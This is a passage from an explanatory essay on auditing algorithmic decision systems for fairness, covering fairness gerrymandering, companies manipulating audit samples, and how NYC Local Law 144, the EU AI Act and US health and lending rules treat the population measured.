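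Any fix needs its own audit. When *KAISEN* recalibrated the scores separately for each insurance category, calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs, but the gap in error rates narrowed in only 19. Adding a separate threshold for each category narrowed the gap in all 48. A hospital that checked only calibration could have reported success while the gap in missed cases grew.

Monitoring after deployment has a similar weakness. *KAISEN*'s alarm detected 40 of 48 deliberately introduced disparities, but all 27 of its false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and 7 of its 8 misses came from another. A hospital that copies an alarm setting from elsewhere may therefore get many false alarms or no true ones.

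### When the audited company picks the population

Some choices make a model look fair, whether or not anyone intends it. Kearns and colleagues call one version "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a chosen result. They give an extreme example of gaps that cancel out. In a population evenly split by race and sex, a model approves all black men and all white women but nobody else. Both sexes and both races then have a 50% approval rate, although the model approves no black women. If creditworthiness is unrelated to race and sex, true positive rates are also equal between the sexes and between the races.

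An audit needs to limit the groups it checks. Kearns and colleagues note that if an auditor can define a group after the fact, any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. They therefore restrict the search to groups with a simple definition, such as combinations of protected attributes. They prove that even this restricted search for the worst-treated group can be computationally hard, although standard learning methods worked on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

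A company can also make a disparity look smaller by choosing which subset to report. The lender could publish only its figure for past borrowers, or only a comparison within bands of credit history. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, warn that controlling for a variable that acts as a proxy for the protected group may hide a disparity. Because each choice can have an honest justification, a regulator should ask for the exclusion chart as well as the gap.

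A company can also manipulate an audit sample deliberately. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where a company submits a sample of its records to an auditor, and a supervisory authority can compare the sample with the full dataset. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group approval rate by the higher one, a ratio that regulators often expect to be at least 0.8. They tested whether altered samples could raise this ratio and still look representative.

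How much a company could improve the ratio without detection depended on the data and on how much of it the company had to hand over. On one income dataset, the true ratio was 0.67. Altered samples containing a tenth of the records reached 0.95 without detection, but samples containing a fifth reached only 0.84. On a dataset about public health coverage, where the true ratio was 0.32, the best undetected small sample reached 0.35, and no larger sample improved the ratio without being detected.

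Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors not let the company choose the sample, and that auditors keep the right to see the full data or ask for more. They also recommend large samples and several different tests of representativeness, since a sample built to pass one test often failed another. Some altered samples passed all of them, so the tests can't replace drawing the sample independently.

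These defences cover only the company's own data. If the full dataset contains only past borrowers, a random sample of it will pass every test and still show the lender's misleading 5-point lead. So the supervisor also has to compare the dataset with the applications.

### What current rules say about the population

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool without a bias audit, as the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The rules, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, require a new audit at least once a year. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the most-selected category's rate.

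Selection rates, like approval rates in lending, can be calculated without outcome data, but they can't be used to test equal opportunity. They also describe only the people the tool assessed. Auditors normally use historical data from the tool's use. If they use test data instead, the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The summary must also state how many people the calculations leave out because their category is unknown, according to the National Law Review. That count would be one line of an exclusion chart.

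The European Union's AI Act comes closer to naming the full population. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text dated July 2026, requires data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers must identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. Testing a credit model only on past borrowers would be hard to reconcile with these duties. Providers may meet the standard by combining datasets, which seems to allow them to add unlabelled applications to repayment records.

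But the act doesn't say which gap to calculate, and Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither it nor the EU's data protection regulation specifies how to measure bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

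The same regulation allows more organisations to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that build them, but it does not require them to look for bias.

American rules give auditors less direction. In lending, Regulation B no longer includes an effects test. In healthcare, a 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required federally funded providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. As adopted, the rule did not specify which metric to use or which population to measure it on.

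Reporting guidance for medical research isn't law, but it is more useful here. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers describe the flow of participants, including how many had the outcome, and give performance with confidence intervals for key groups. STANDING Together, a set of recommendations from the same year, advises people who compile health datasets to document who is missing and why. Researchers could follow both and still report a true positive rate for tested patients only, but readers would have a chance of noticing that untested patients were left out.
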